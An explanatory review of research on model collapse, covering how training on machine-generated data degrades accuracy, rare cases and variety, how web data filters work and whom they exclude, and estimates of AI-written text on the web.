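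This result is compatible with the one for accumulation, because error can stay bounded and still be higher than it would be with real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start with a fixed amount of real data and ask whether error grows without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether error falls to zero as the total amount of data grows. In the table above, the error after 1,000 generations of accumulation is only 0.164, but the same number of real examples would have reduced it to 0.00009. The two teams disagree about whether to call this collapse because they define the word differently.

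Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on different mixtures of real and synthetic examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the test error. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it. In some cases, removing all the synthetic examples lowered the error more than doubling the number of real ones did. The error depended on both the number of real examples and their share of the total.

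Dohmatob and colleagues also used a simplified neural network to examine whether synthetic data harm larger models less. When the synthetic data were clearly different from the real data, larger models were generally harmed more. Their theory predicts that this can reverse once a model is large enough to fit every training example exactly, although the harm does not disappear.

### Conditions that researchers have found since

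In the accumulation examples so far, real data arrive only at the start. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which every round adds a mix of new real and synthetic data, and the learner cannot tell them apart. When the task is to estimate an average, pooling all the data works as long as some real data keep arriving. If less than half of the new data are synthetic, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the expected squared error, as it would with real data alone. If 90 percent are synthetic, halving the error requires multiplying the number of rounds by about 32.

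The error in this loop can fall to zero even though the synthetic share does not, because the synthetic data come from the latest model and improve with it. This does not contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, which assumes that the source of synthetic data stays equally flawed.

Amin and colleagues also show that when the synthetic share is high enough, giving extra weight to the first round, which contains only real data, produces a more accurate average than weighting all data equally. Developers need to know only when they collected each example, which is easier to record than whether a person or a model produced it.

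Classification needs a larger share of real data. Suppose a model has to learn the temperature above which a vaccine spoils. The true limit is 8 degrees, but the first model saw no examples between 8 and 10 and puts the limit at 10, so it wrongly labels a batch stored at 9 degrees as usable. If the model supplies 60 percent of the new labels, most labels at 9 degrees are wrong, and a learner that minimises disagreements with its data keeps the limit at 10. If the model supplies 40 percent, the correct labels eventually outnumber the wrong ones. Amin and colleagues prove that this standard learning method can stop improving once more than half of the new labels are synthetic.

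They also construct algorithms that avoid the problem, at least if computation is unlimited. The algorithms can use the earlier models as well as the data. In the vaccine example, a label that contradicts the previous model must be real, because the model would have given the other answer. The proof assumes that the real labels are free of errors, but human labels seldom are.

For generative models, Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study maximum likelihood under accumulation. They prove that, under standard technical conditions, its estimate still approaches the truth as the number of samples grows, even after many generations and as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples per generation has to grow with the planned number of generations, but very slowly. Going from a thousand to a million generations requires less than 16 times as many samples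 per generation.

Barzilai and Shamir's bound holds with high probability for a single run of the loop, whereas the regression result describes an average over many runs. Xu and colleagues argue that the single run matters more for large language models, because developers cannot afford to run the loop many times and average the results.

One of the technical conditions is smoothness, which roughly means that a small change in a model's parameters cannot change its output drastically. Barzilai and Shamir construct a counterexample in which this condition fails. The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The first model is almost perfect but gives a tiny probability to values between 2 and 3. In about one run in five, at least one synthetic sample lands there. The family of models allows an extremely narrow spike, so the second model can make that stray value enormously probable, and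 doing so increases the likelihood more than fitting the other samples well. The second model is then badly wrong, even though all the real data are still in its training set.

Barzilai and Shamir describe the construction as artificial and doubt that a smooth family of models could fail in this way. They also believe that neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately. This is less certain for the condition that every small change in the parameters has a noticeable effect, because in large networks many different parameter settings give almost the same model.

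Real data can also reach a model indirectly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. A model can avoid collapse while training only on synthetic data if the model supplying that data learns from stable sources. But a model usually collapses if it receives data, even through intermediaries, from another model that has no stable source and keeps drifting.

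Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi found that, in the exponential families for which they proved that the loop collapses, including even one data point from the true distribution can prevent the collapse. If one of the $n$ samples in every generation is real, it pulls each statistic back towards its true average, and the expected distance from that average is multiplied by $1-1/n$ each generation.

This pull keeps the model from getting stuck but is too weak to make it accurate. Suppose a model learns a fair coin's probability of heads from 1,000 tosses per generation, one real and 999 generated by the previous model. In the long run, the learned probability is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. An item with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear among the real samples only about once in a thousand generations, and would often disappear soon afterwards.

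The result also does not show that one real document would protect a large neural network, since the proof does not cover such networks. Even if a similar theorem held for them, it would rule out only permanent collapse to a fixed output, and a model can be much worse than its predecessor without reaching that point.

### Which regime resembles actual training?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement is a poor description of pretraining, because the text already on the internet remains available after a model is trained. Synthetic text is added to it, and people keep adding more. Developers also have large collections from before chatbots became common, so they do not need to start saving human text now. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion, which fits accumulation better than replacement.

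On this basis, Schaeffer and colleagues predict that average test error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit. They expect models to lose some of the tail, but cannot say how much or how quickly. They also note that researchers had not yet worked out how replacement and accumulation affect measures other than test error. The case for accumulation comes largely from overlapping teams, since Schaeffer also co-wrote *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and *Collapse or Thrive?*. But the proofs by Barzilai and Shamir provide separate support, and Amin and colleagues derive the same factor of $\pi^2/6$ for averages.

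The argument about the internet does not necessarily apply to post-training. Schaeffer and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that their conditions may miss other important settings. A developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own latest answers comes much closer to replacing old data with new, although selecting which answers to train on changes the process.

Full accumulation also unrealistically assumes that every model trains on all the data produced so far. Kazdan and colleagues point out that computing budgets may not keep up with the growth of synthetic data, so they tested a compromise in which all data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. They compared it with the other regimes in five settings, including linear regression and language models trained on TinyStories. With this compromise, test error was always higher than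 under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

When Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2025, no one had proved in general that the error must level off if each model trains on a subset of the accumulated data, but a simple case shows why it can. Suppose each model estimates the mean of a bell curve with known variance. Each new synthetic set is a smaller part of the pool, so the pool's average stabilizes. Drawing a subset adds a sampling error that stays about the same size in every generation. The expected squared error levels off at about 2.9 times that of the first model, compared with 1.6 times when models train on the whole pool.

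Under a fixed budget, a rare item missing from one training set stays in the pool, so the next model may learn it even if the current one does not. Under replacement, the item is lost for good. An item missing from the original real data can be learned only if new real data include it.

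## Which kinds of reliability decline first, and how can a developer tell?

Average error hides much of the damage a training-data feedback loop can do, so several teams have measured factual accuracy, performance on rare cases and variety separately. Models often start to lose rare words and facts while their writing still looks sound, but the order of decline varies between experiments. Most of these experiments used small models and little or no real data after the first generation.

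### Facts and fluency

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025), Keisha, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 8,000 short blocks of Wikipedia text for about 15 generations. The model's own continuations made up 25, 50 or 100 percent of each training set. After each generation, they tested the model on 500 exam questions about history, geography, religion and general facts. Each question had four answer choices, so guessing would score 25 percent.

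Accuracy fell while the answers were still well formed and the model still gave them high probability. Later, the model stopped following instructions and scored close to chance. The decline came earlier when a larger share of the training data was synthetic. When half the data was synthetic, the original model answered a question about Spanish motives in the Americas correctly, choosing expanding Spanish territory with a probability of 0.999. By the fourth generation, the model chose "escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.928.

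The timing of the decline depended on the wording of the prompt. In a loop that used half-synthetic training data, accuracy on American history questions collapsed by about generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but only around generation 8 when it asked for a short answer. Part of the decline may reflect difficulty with the prompt format rather than lost facts. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the average accuracies in the paper's statistical appendix (0.41 to 0.72) are higher than any value in the corresponding plot.

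*FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that avoids the problem of format. The model gets a passage with one true and one false continuation, and is marked correct if it gives the true one a higher probability. The training loop is also milder. At each stage the latest model rewrites all the earlier text and the researchers add new human text, so the human share falls from 100 to about 15 percent over six stages. With Llama and Gemma models, the researchers could not reliably observe collapse in fewer than six stages.

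In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues studied continual pretraining, in which developers train an existing base model further on a large body of text. Accuracy fell consistently over the generations when a high share of the text was synthetic.

Facts can also go out of date. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained OPT-125M on 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed between generations. The faster the facts changed, the less accurate the model became and the more often it gave outdated answers. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights (the numbers a network learns) retained more when the facts stayed fixed, but gave outdated answers more often when the facts changed.

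### Missed findings in medical reports

Medicine depends heavily on rare cases. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran several feedback loops with medical data for four generations. In their main experiments, each model started from the same pretrained weights and learned only from its predecessor's output.

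One of these models, R2GenGPT, writes reports on chest X-rays. Each generation was trained on the same 9,781 real X-rays, but with reports written by the previous generation. Over four generations, the share of its reports that were unique fell from 96.2 to 0.9 percent. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite a critical abnormality, rose from 13.3 to 40.3 percent. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20 percent, so the model got worse mainly by omitting real findings.

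These figures warrant caution. In one passage of the preprint, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82 to 30 percent, but in another, the last model reported it in 95 percent of all images. The model also generated its reports with beam search, which would make them more alike even without a feedback loop.

He and colleagues also asked two physicians to edit 100 hospital discharge summaries until they were acceptable, without telling them which generation of model had produced each one. The physicians changed 57 percent of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65 percent from its successor, and about 88 percent from the next two. Even the first model did poorly by this measure, but the third and fourth saved the physicians almost no work.

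### Does variety go first?

Theory predicts that rare items disappear first because they are the easiest to lose by chance. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) likewise summarises the early experiments as showing that models first under-represent rare patterns while average performance looks stable, and that their output narrows visibly only later.

Some newer results fit this order. Le repeated the OPT-125M experiment of Shumailov and colleagues, but had the models write without prompts so that no human text could enter through them. Of the words in the original training set that were outside the 1,000 most common, a quarter were missing after one generation and 41 percent after ten. When half of each training set was fresh human text, the missing share levelled off at 11 percent.

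*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that a single round of large-scale training on synthetic data does not necessarily increase test error, even though the synthetic text contains a narrower range of word sequences. Textbook-style synthetic data, however, did produce patterns typical of model collapse.

An average score can also hide a growing gap between strong and weak skills. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on accumulated synthetic data and tested it on school mathematics problems. The model got better at problems about money and data, which it already handled well, and worse at algebra and scheduling, which it handled poorly. These results are estimates, because the researchers used a language model to label the skills each problem required and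 a statistical model to infer how well Llama had mastered them.

Other results do not fit the expected order. Le also trained simple models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* to predict each word from the previous two. When data accumulated, every rare word stayed in the training set, yet perplexity on human text still rose by about 30 percent. The medical notes in the following table, from another experiment by He and colleagues, are also hard to reconcile with the expected order.

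| Source of the notes | Distinct words | Distinct medical terms | Distinct words as a share of all words | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 18,970 | 656 | 4.2% | 17 |
| Generation 1 | 18,258 | 464 | 7.0% | 81 |
| Generation 2 | 10,988 | 379 | 4.0% | 214 |
| Generation 3 | 7,494 | 303 | 2.6% | 440 |
| Generation 4 | 5,850 | 222 | 2.0% | 787 |

Between the first and last of the four synthetic sets, which are similar in length, the number of distinct words fell by 68 percent and the number of medical terms by 52 percent. Medical terms seem to disappear before general vocabulary when the first synthetic set is compared with the real notes, but the figures imply that this set has about 40 percent fewer words, which would by itself reduce the number of distinct medical terms. Perplexity rose nearly fivefold in the first generation, so a developer could have detected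 the decline from average error at least as early as from variety.

Vocabulary can even grow while irrelevant words replace clinical ones. When He and colleagues ran the loop with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients, the number of distinct words more than tripled, but terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5 percent less frequent.

Adding real data can reduce a model's average error without restoring variety to its output. In a loop with 5,000 radiology reports per generation, the fourth-generation model had a perplexity of 211 on real reports when all its training data were synthetic. When a quarter of the data were real, the perplexity was 8.2, not far above the first model's 5.4. But the model trained on mixed data used only 43 distinct words in its output, compared with 62 for the all-synthetic model and several thousand originally. The sampling settings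 favoured common words and probably contributed to the loss of vocabulary.

There is some direct evidence, mainly from one small model, that factual accuracy declines before fluency. The evidence that variety declines before average error rises is mixed, with results that vary by model, data and measure of variety.

### Do communities with little data lose most?

In a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, researchers argue that model collapse amplifies the harm that generative models already do to low-resource communities. These communities, such as speakers of small languages, have little text or other material available for training. The researchers expect feedback loops to shift training data further towards dominant viewpoints, and to make models perform worse and use more energy for under-represented groups. They add that under every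 definition of collapse, some culture already faces the worst case.

The counting model described earlier gives this argument some support, because its time to total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data. A language with a million tokens has about a billionth of the public text that Schaeffer and colleagues assume is available, so a counting model trained on that language alone would collapse about a billion times sooner. A large multilingual model might do better, because it can apply some of what it learns from other languages to this one.

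There is little direct evidence of how feedback loops affect small groups, and none of the experiments above followed a small language or minority dialect through a loop. The closest evidence comes from a diffusion model that He and colleagues first trained on 5,534 real chest X-rays. Over four generations, the share of images that appeared to show male patients rose from 53 to 70 percent. Chance alone would typically change the share by only about 1.3 percentage points, so the model probably favoured male images systematically, although the program that classified each patient's sex may instead have made more mistakes as the images deteriorated. Women made up nearly half of the original data, so the result is weak evidence of what happens to very small groups.

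### Warning signs and how to compute them

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, recommend monitoring for a rise in the probability of common tokens, a fall in entropy and in the number of distinct word sequences, and an early decline in performance on rare names and topics.

Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Entropy is 0.65 for the earlier weather notes, where the probabilities are 0.70 for rain, 0.29 for sun and 0.01 for hail. If the model stops predicting hail and gives rain 0.71, entropy falls to 0.60. But if it stops predicting hail and makes rain and sun equally likely, entropy rises to 0.69. A fall in entropy is therefore a reason to investigate, but steady or rising entropy does not show that the model has kept the rare cases.

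To measure distinct word sequences, a developer divides the number of different three-word sequences in a sample by the total number. "The cat sat and the cat sat" contains five, of which four are different, so the score is 80 percent. Longer samples repeat more sequences, so the samples from every generation need to be the same length. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which each generation answers the same prompts with the same sampling settings. The same program then converts every generation's answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and the researchers measure how spread out the answers are.

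Averages can stay almost constant while the spread around them shrinks, which is why *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* calls shrinking variance a "silent killer". In He and colleagues' study of radiology reports, the average length of the section giving the radiologist's conclusions fell only from 39 to 34 words, but its standard deviation fell from 34 to 7. By the last generation, 95 percent of reports followed a narrow template.

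Error on a fixed set of rare cases is more informative than either measure of variety, provided the set is large enough. If a model gets 80 percent of 20 rare cases right, chance alone typically moves the score by about 9 points, which could hide a serious decline. With 200 cases, it moves by about 3 points. Developers should have people choose and label the cases before the loop starts, and should keep the cases out of all training data.

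Automatic scoring can also mislead. Keisha and colleagues used a language program to judge whether each answer agreed with the correct one. In late generations, the model trained only on synthetic data produced long strings of gibberish, but its score rose because the gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

A calibration curve requires questions with known answers. The developer groups the model's answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 real questions. It is 95 percent confident in 400 answers, of which 320 (80 percent) are correct, and 60 percent confident in the other 600, of which 360 (60 percent) are correct. The gap is 15 points in the first group and zero in the second. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 6 points.

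None of the experiments above included such a curve over the generations. The measure behind the "false confidence" that He and colleagues describe compares how predictable the model's own reports are to it with how predictable real reports are, so it cannot show how often a diagnosis made with 90 percent confidence is right. Keisha and colleagues' examples of wrong answers with high probability are closer to evidence of miscalibration, but the overall effect of these loops on calibration is still largely unmeasured.

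Developers can also inspect a data set before training on it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) compares three statistics with those of text written before generative AI was widely used: the variety of vocabulary, how steeply frequency falls from common to rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. Synthetic text tends to produce less disagreement. Contracts, clinical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive and can cause false alarms, so the method uses a separate threshold for each field. In a small fine-tuning check, the researchers found no loss of accuracy caused by the contaminated text, so a developer has to train on an unusual data set to find out whether it is harmful.

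### Comparing matched models

The most direct test is to train the same model with and without the suspect data. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) describes such a comparison, in which researchers pretrained two small models, GPT-2 and OLMo, on mixtures with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent synthetic text.

Leaving data out also makes the training set smaller, so a developer needs to compare at least three models. Suppose a company has eight million real documents and two million of uncertain origin. One model trains on the real documents only, another on all ten million, and a third on the eight million plus two million additional real documents. Comparing the first two shows whether the company should discard the documents of uncertain origin. Comparing the last two shows how much less useful those documents are than real ones. All three models should start from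 the same weights and train for the same number of steps, and the company should repeat each run with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

Shabgahi and colleagues found that one round may be too few to reveal a slow decline. To study a longer loop, the company can let each model generate part of the next training set. *SIGMA* compares restarting from the same base model in every generation, which isolates the effect of the data, with carrying the weights forward, which adds the effect of repeated training.

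A developer should test every model on real data collected before the loop began, and report results for common and rare cases separately. But a test with old answers will count outdated answers as correct. Le's experiment with changing facts suggests that this could hide a real problem, so the test also needs recent questions whose answers people have checked against real-world evidence without relying on a model.

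Test data labelled or generated by earlier models in the loop would hide the damage. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and an earlier model labelled 40 of those 50 as normal but got everything else right. A later model that reproduces these labels exactly scores 100 percent on them, and if it is always certain, its calibration looks perfect too, but it misses 80 percent of the collapsed lungs. If the X-rays are also synthetic, the test may contain no collapsed lungs.

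The same gap appears in the experiments. In He and colleagues' all-synthetic radiology loop, the last model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports, close to the minimum of 1, but 211 on real ones. In Keisha and colleagues' all-synthetic loop, perplexity on the model's own text hardly changed between generations 5 and 10, while perplexity on real Wikipedia text kept rising.

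## What does filtering web data remove, and what does it let through?

In most of the loops described so far, model output went straight into the next training set. Developers who train on web text filter it first and discard most of the pages they collect. Some machine-generated text gets through. The filters also remove human writing, more from some groups than from others.

### From the crawl to clean text

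A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. It cannot reach pages behind logins or inside apps, and some sites block it. As a result, Common Crawl, the archive many developers start with, leaves out many major social media platforms. There is also only enough time to crawl some of the pages whose addresses have been found. Common Crawl chooses among them mainly by harmonic centrality, which is high for sites that can be reached from the rest of the web through few links.

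In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) found that a site's centrality is a poor guide to whether its text is useful. Ostendorff, who works for the foundation that runs Common Crawl, scored three million pages with ten classifiers that developers use to select training data. In a simulated crawl of a tenth of the pages, starting with the most central sites yielded 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as a random order, depending on the classifier. A crawler given each site's quality in advance would have found 4 to 8 times as many. The central sites covered only about half as many top-level domains (endings such as .com or .si) as the random order.

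Next, software extracts the main text of each page and strips out menus and other boilerplate, which often leaves little text. In their study of AI text on the web, Visokay and colleagues could use only 58 percent of Common Crawl's captures since 2019 because the rest had fewer than 500 characters of readable text. A threshold like this excludes standalone comments, posts and reviews.

The pipeline then sorts pages by language, and software easily confuses closely related languages. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) describe text collections they built for seven South Slavic languages. They note that two large multilingual collections, FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0, contain no Montenegrin and much more Bosnian than Serbian, and they suspect faulty language identification. Their own collection, which also uses each site's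 national domain, has 3.7 billion words of Serbian, 1.0 billion of Bosnian and 0.3 billion of Montenegrin. FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 may still contain Montenegrin text under another label, but a developer who wants a model to write Montenegrin cannot find it.

Developers also remove duplicates, because the web contains many copies of texts such as privacy policies. This can increase the share of rare material in the data. If 400 of 1,000 pages are copies of one privacy policy, removing the 399 spare copies raises the share of a page that occurs once from 0.10 to 0.17 percent. But developers have to choose how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues mask numbers, punctuation and links when they compare paragraphs, to catch texts that differ only in their figures. Two bus timetables with the same wording and different times could therefore count as duplicates.

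### What quality filters favour

A quality filter scores each remaining page for how useful it is likely to be in training. The filter is usually a small classifier trained to recognise text that resembles a reference collection, which in older filters was often Wikipedia, books and news. Developers then keep the highest-scoring pages, for example the top 10 percent.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) treated it as an open question whether such filters help, because several large collections had been built without them. Classifiers have since become the usual choice. Four well-known dataset projects, DataComp-LM, FineWeb-Edu, Nemotron-CC and GneissWeb, all use at least one.

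There is some evidence that classifiers help select better training data. Ostendorff reports an experiment by Yu and colleagues (2025), who simulated crawling a collection of 900 million pages. When a classifier chose which pages to fetch, the resulting language model reached 95.3 percent of the performance that an ideal selection would have given. Random crawling reached 78.1 percent, and fetching the most-linked pages first reached 69.5 percent.

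A high score can mean different things in different filters. Ostendorff found that the DataComp-LM classifier, which was trained on English text, gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005. One of the Nemotron-CC classifiers, also trained on English, scored English sites higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.37 for non-English sites. The two classifiers are unlikely to both be measuring the quality of the non-English pages.

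Filters can also reproduce social differences. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a test of a filter trained on Wikipedia, books and news. The researchers ran it on articles from American high school newspapers, which they matched with data on each school's surroundings. The filter gave higher scores to articles from schools that were larger, in cities, or in areas with better-educated residents and more expensive homes. It also strongly favored certain topics and styles, which may explain part of this pattern.

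*AboutMe* (2024) studied filters using the pages on which website owners describe themselves. One filter scored sites about news, film and books higher, and sites about cleaning and repair, hair and beauty, or insurance and dental care lower. Topic mattered more than geography, as the largest regional effect was about a sixth of the largest topic effect. *QuRating* (2024) reports similar patterns for quality ratings based on a language model. Selecting for writing style removed more pages by YouTubers and hackers, while selecting for educational value removed more pages by bands and DJs.

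According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), African American Language is often under-represented and misrepresented in open training collections. One known cause is that the list of blocked words developers used for C4, an older collection, removed a disproportionate amount of text in that dialect.

Suppose a filter keeps 10 percent of all pages but only 5 percent of those written in some dialect. The dialect's share of the training set is then half its share of the web, and collecting more pages does not change that.

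Most of these studies measured what a filter removes, not how the resulting model performs. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) comes closer to measuring performance. The researchers trained one version of a filter only on English examples and used it to select text in many languages. With one-billion-parameter models, this version did as well as the alternatives. With eight-billion-parameter models, it fell behind on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, which a developer who tested the filter only on small models would have missed.

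*FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) audited how well the FineWeb collections cover cultural topics in different parts of the world. Every topic had some coverage in every region, but the amount varied more than a hundredfold between regions. For 21 percent of the combinations of topic and region, there was no benchmark that could reveal a gap.

Ostendorff proposes using classifiers earlier, during the crawl. The crawler would fetch three pages from each site, score them, and save the rest of the site only if those pages scored well. With a small budget, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling all sites equally. But it would also make a filter's mistakes harder to undo, because a developer who later built a better filter could not apply it to pages the crawler had never saved.

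### Mixing sources and repeating text

In the last step, the developer decides how much each source contributes to training. The developer can give a scarce source extra weight, but if no more text exists, the model trains on the same documents repeatedly. Suppose a training run uses a trillion tokens, and the developer wants 5 percent of them to be in a language that has only 2 billion tokens of text. The model would train on each document 25 times.

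Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured how much repeated training data harms a model. They trained language models with 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web pages that had already been deduplicated. In the runs with repetition, 10 percent of the training tokens came from a small pool of documents repeated many times, and the other 90 percent came from documents outside that pool. Within each comparison, the researchers kept the total amount of training the same and varied only the size of the pool, and therefore the number of repeats. They tested every model on about 150 million tokens of separate text.

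Repeating a moderately small pool of tokens did the most harm. The largest model, which trained on about 7 billion tokens, did worst when its training data repeated a pool of roughly 5 million tokens 100 to 150 times. At the worst point, test error was 1.0 to 4.2 percent higher than without repetition, depending on the model and the length of training.

This matters because lowering the error by a few percent takes a great deal of computation. At its worst point, the largest model did only as well as a model trained without repetition using 67 percent of the computation, a loss of 33 percent. If the repeated text had merely been useless, the loss would have been closer to 10 percent. The smallest model's loss was 19 percent.

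A likely reason for the peak is that memorising competes with general learning. When the pool is large and the model sees it only a few times, memorising it helps little. When the pool is tiny, memorising it takes up little of the model's capacity. In between, the model can reduce its training error by memorising a substantial amount of text, but it then learns less about the patterns that would help with new text. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a linear regression with duplicated examples, so the cause is probably not specific to language models.

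The exact losses are uncertain because the researchers converted errors into computation using a curve fitted to only six models. Larger models reached their worst point at fewer repeats. Extending that trend puts the worst point for a model with 7 billion parameters at about eight repeats, but that model would be twenty times the size of the largest one tested. Chudnovsky and colleagues also cite earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeating an entire collection up to about four times did almost no harm.

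For the scarce language, repeating documents may still do more good than harm. The experiment measured error on general educational text, and speakers of that language might prefer a model trained 25 times on its few documents to one trained on hardly any text in the language. All the repeated text was ordinary web text, so the damage does not depend on synthetic data. Machine-generated pages that follow one template might have a similar effect, but the experiment tested only exact copies.

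### How much machine text is on the web?

The estimate of 24 percent by Visokay and colleagues depends heavily on how they corrected for detector errors. Suppose a detector catches a share $s$ of machine-text pages and wrongly flags a share $f$ of human ones. If the true share of machine text is $\theta$, the share of pages it flags is

$$q=s\theta+f(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

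For example, if a detector flags 20 percent of pages, catches 72 percent of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5 percent of human-written ones, about 23 percent of the pages are actually machine-written.

To estimate how often their detectors mistake human writing for AI text, Visokay and colleagues ran them on 30 crawls from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the pages that combined English with another language. To check that these flags were mistakes, the researchers ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the pages. It flagged two of them, compared with 1,593 for Open Pangram.

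Estimating how much machine text a detector catches is harder, because nobody knows which recent pages a model wrote. The researchers therefore used benchmark texts of known origin. Open Pangram caught about 72 percent of fully machine-written English texts but only 36 percent of non-English ones. The non-English benchmark used models from around 2023 and contained no French, Spanish or Japanese.

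This makes the non-English estimate, 17 percent of pages, less certain than the English-only estimate of 33 percent. If a detector flags 6 percent of pages, rarely flags human text and catches 36 percent of machine text, the true share of machine text is about 17 percent. If it catches half, the true share is 12 percent.

The full method is a statistical model that combines two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars. It lets their error rates vary with factors such as language and page length, and weights the sampled pages to match the whole crawl. The estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram, because on actual web pages Binoculars was at most about 4 percentage points more likely to flag machine text than human text.

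Most of the growth in machine text has been on small sites. Visokay and colleagues divided domains into six tiers by how well connected they are, and the two least connected tiers account for nearly four-fifths of the total increase since December 2021. Those tiers include the websites of a German hair salon and a dog-walking service in Louisville. Machine text is rarest in the best-connected tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive.

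Pew Research Center found much less machine text in every type of domain, but ranked the types in the same order.

| Domain | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026, corrected for detector errors | Pew Research Center, 2026 crawls, share of English pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Correcting for detector errors cannot explain the whole difference. In Pew's setup, Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72 percent of machine text, the correction would raise Pew's overall figure from 10 percent to only about 13 percent. To reach 33 percent, the detector would have to miss about 70 percent of machine text.

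The detector may well have missed more AI-generated text for Pew than for Visokay and colleagues. Pew chose a threshold that matched the results of a commercial detector, and Pew's lower rate of false flags suggests that this threshold was stricter. Short pages, which Visokay and colleagues excluded, probably lowered Pew's figure too. The differences between types of site are therefore better established than the overall level of AI-generated text.

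### Can developers filter out machine text?

Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages, of which 240 are machine text and 760 are human text. A detector catches 90 percent of the machine pages and wrongly flags 2 percent of the human pages. If the developer removes every flagged page, 24 machine pages and about 745 human pages remain, so the share of machine text falls from 24 percent to 3.1 percent.

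Now suppose that 100 of the human pages come from one group of writers, and that the detector wrongly flags 20 percent of their pages. After filtering, the group's share of the human text falls from 13.2 to 11.0 percent. The overall rate of false flags is only 4.4 percent, so the developer might not notice the loss.

Real detectors can do worse than this. At the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured, filtering with Open Pangram would reduce the share of machine text from 33 to about 12 percent on English-only pages and from 17 to about 12 percent on non-English pages. It would also remove more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages. False flags clustered within domains, which suggests that features of a site's template, rather than the writing, sometimes triggered the detector.

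*On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main alternatives. Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in a model's output that a matching program can recognise. It helps only if the model's developer uses it, and Guo and colleagues cite tests that found no significant evidence of watermarks in popular public models. Classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text work well on similar text but often fail when the subject or the generating model changes.

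Statistical detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. Paraphrasing can mislead them, and so can stock phrases that both people and models use. Guo and colleagues therefore focus on the least predictable words. In one test on news articles, the least predictable 15 percent of words in each machine text were 9.7 times as probable as the least predictable 15 percent in human text, compared with 1.4 times for highly predictable words. Machine text seems to contain fewer surprising words, so detectors are probably most prone to mistake plain or formulaic human writing for machine text.

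A developer can also test whole batches of documents instead of single pages, as Myakala and colleagues do. When they set the test's threshold with a simple method, false alarms were four times as common as intended. They also warn that the filter starts to discard good data once a developer removes more text than is machine-generated.

Ordinary quality filters cannot replace detectors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a search of part of FineWeb for 36 machine-made nonsense pages that Common Crawl had captured. The search found one, which the language filter had scored as English with a confidence of 0.985. Most of the pages did not get through, but a filter that looks at surface features cannot tell whether a text is true or even meaningful.

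Using records of where and when a page came from avoids some of these problems. Crawls from before 2022 contain almost no machine-generated text, so a developer can use them without a detector. But a model trained only on these crawls would miss newer material, including facts that have changed. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found that 82 percent of the texts in their 2024 collection were not in the one from 2021 and 2022.

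Selecting by source has a similar drawback. Taking only .edu and .gov pages would keep the share of machine text at about 6 percent, but it would exclude the pages of hair salons and dog walkers, including those they write themselves.

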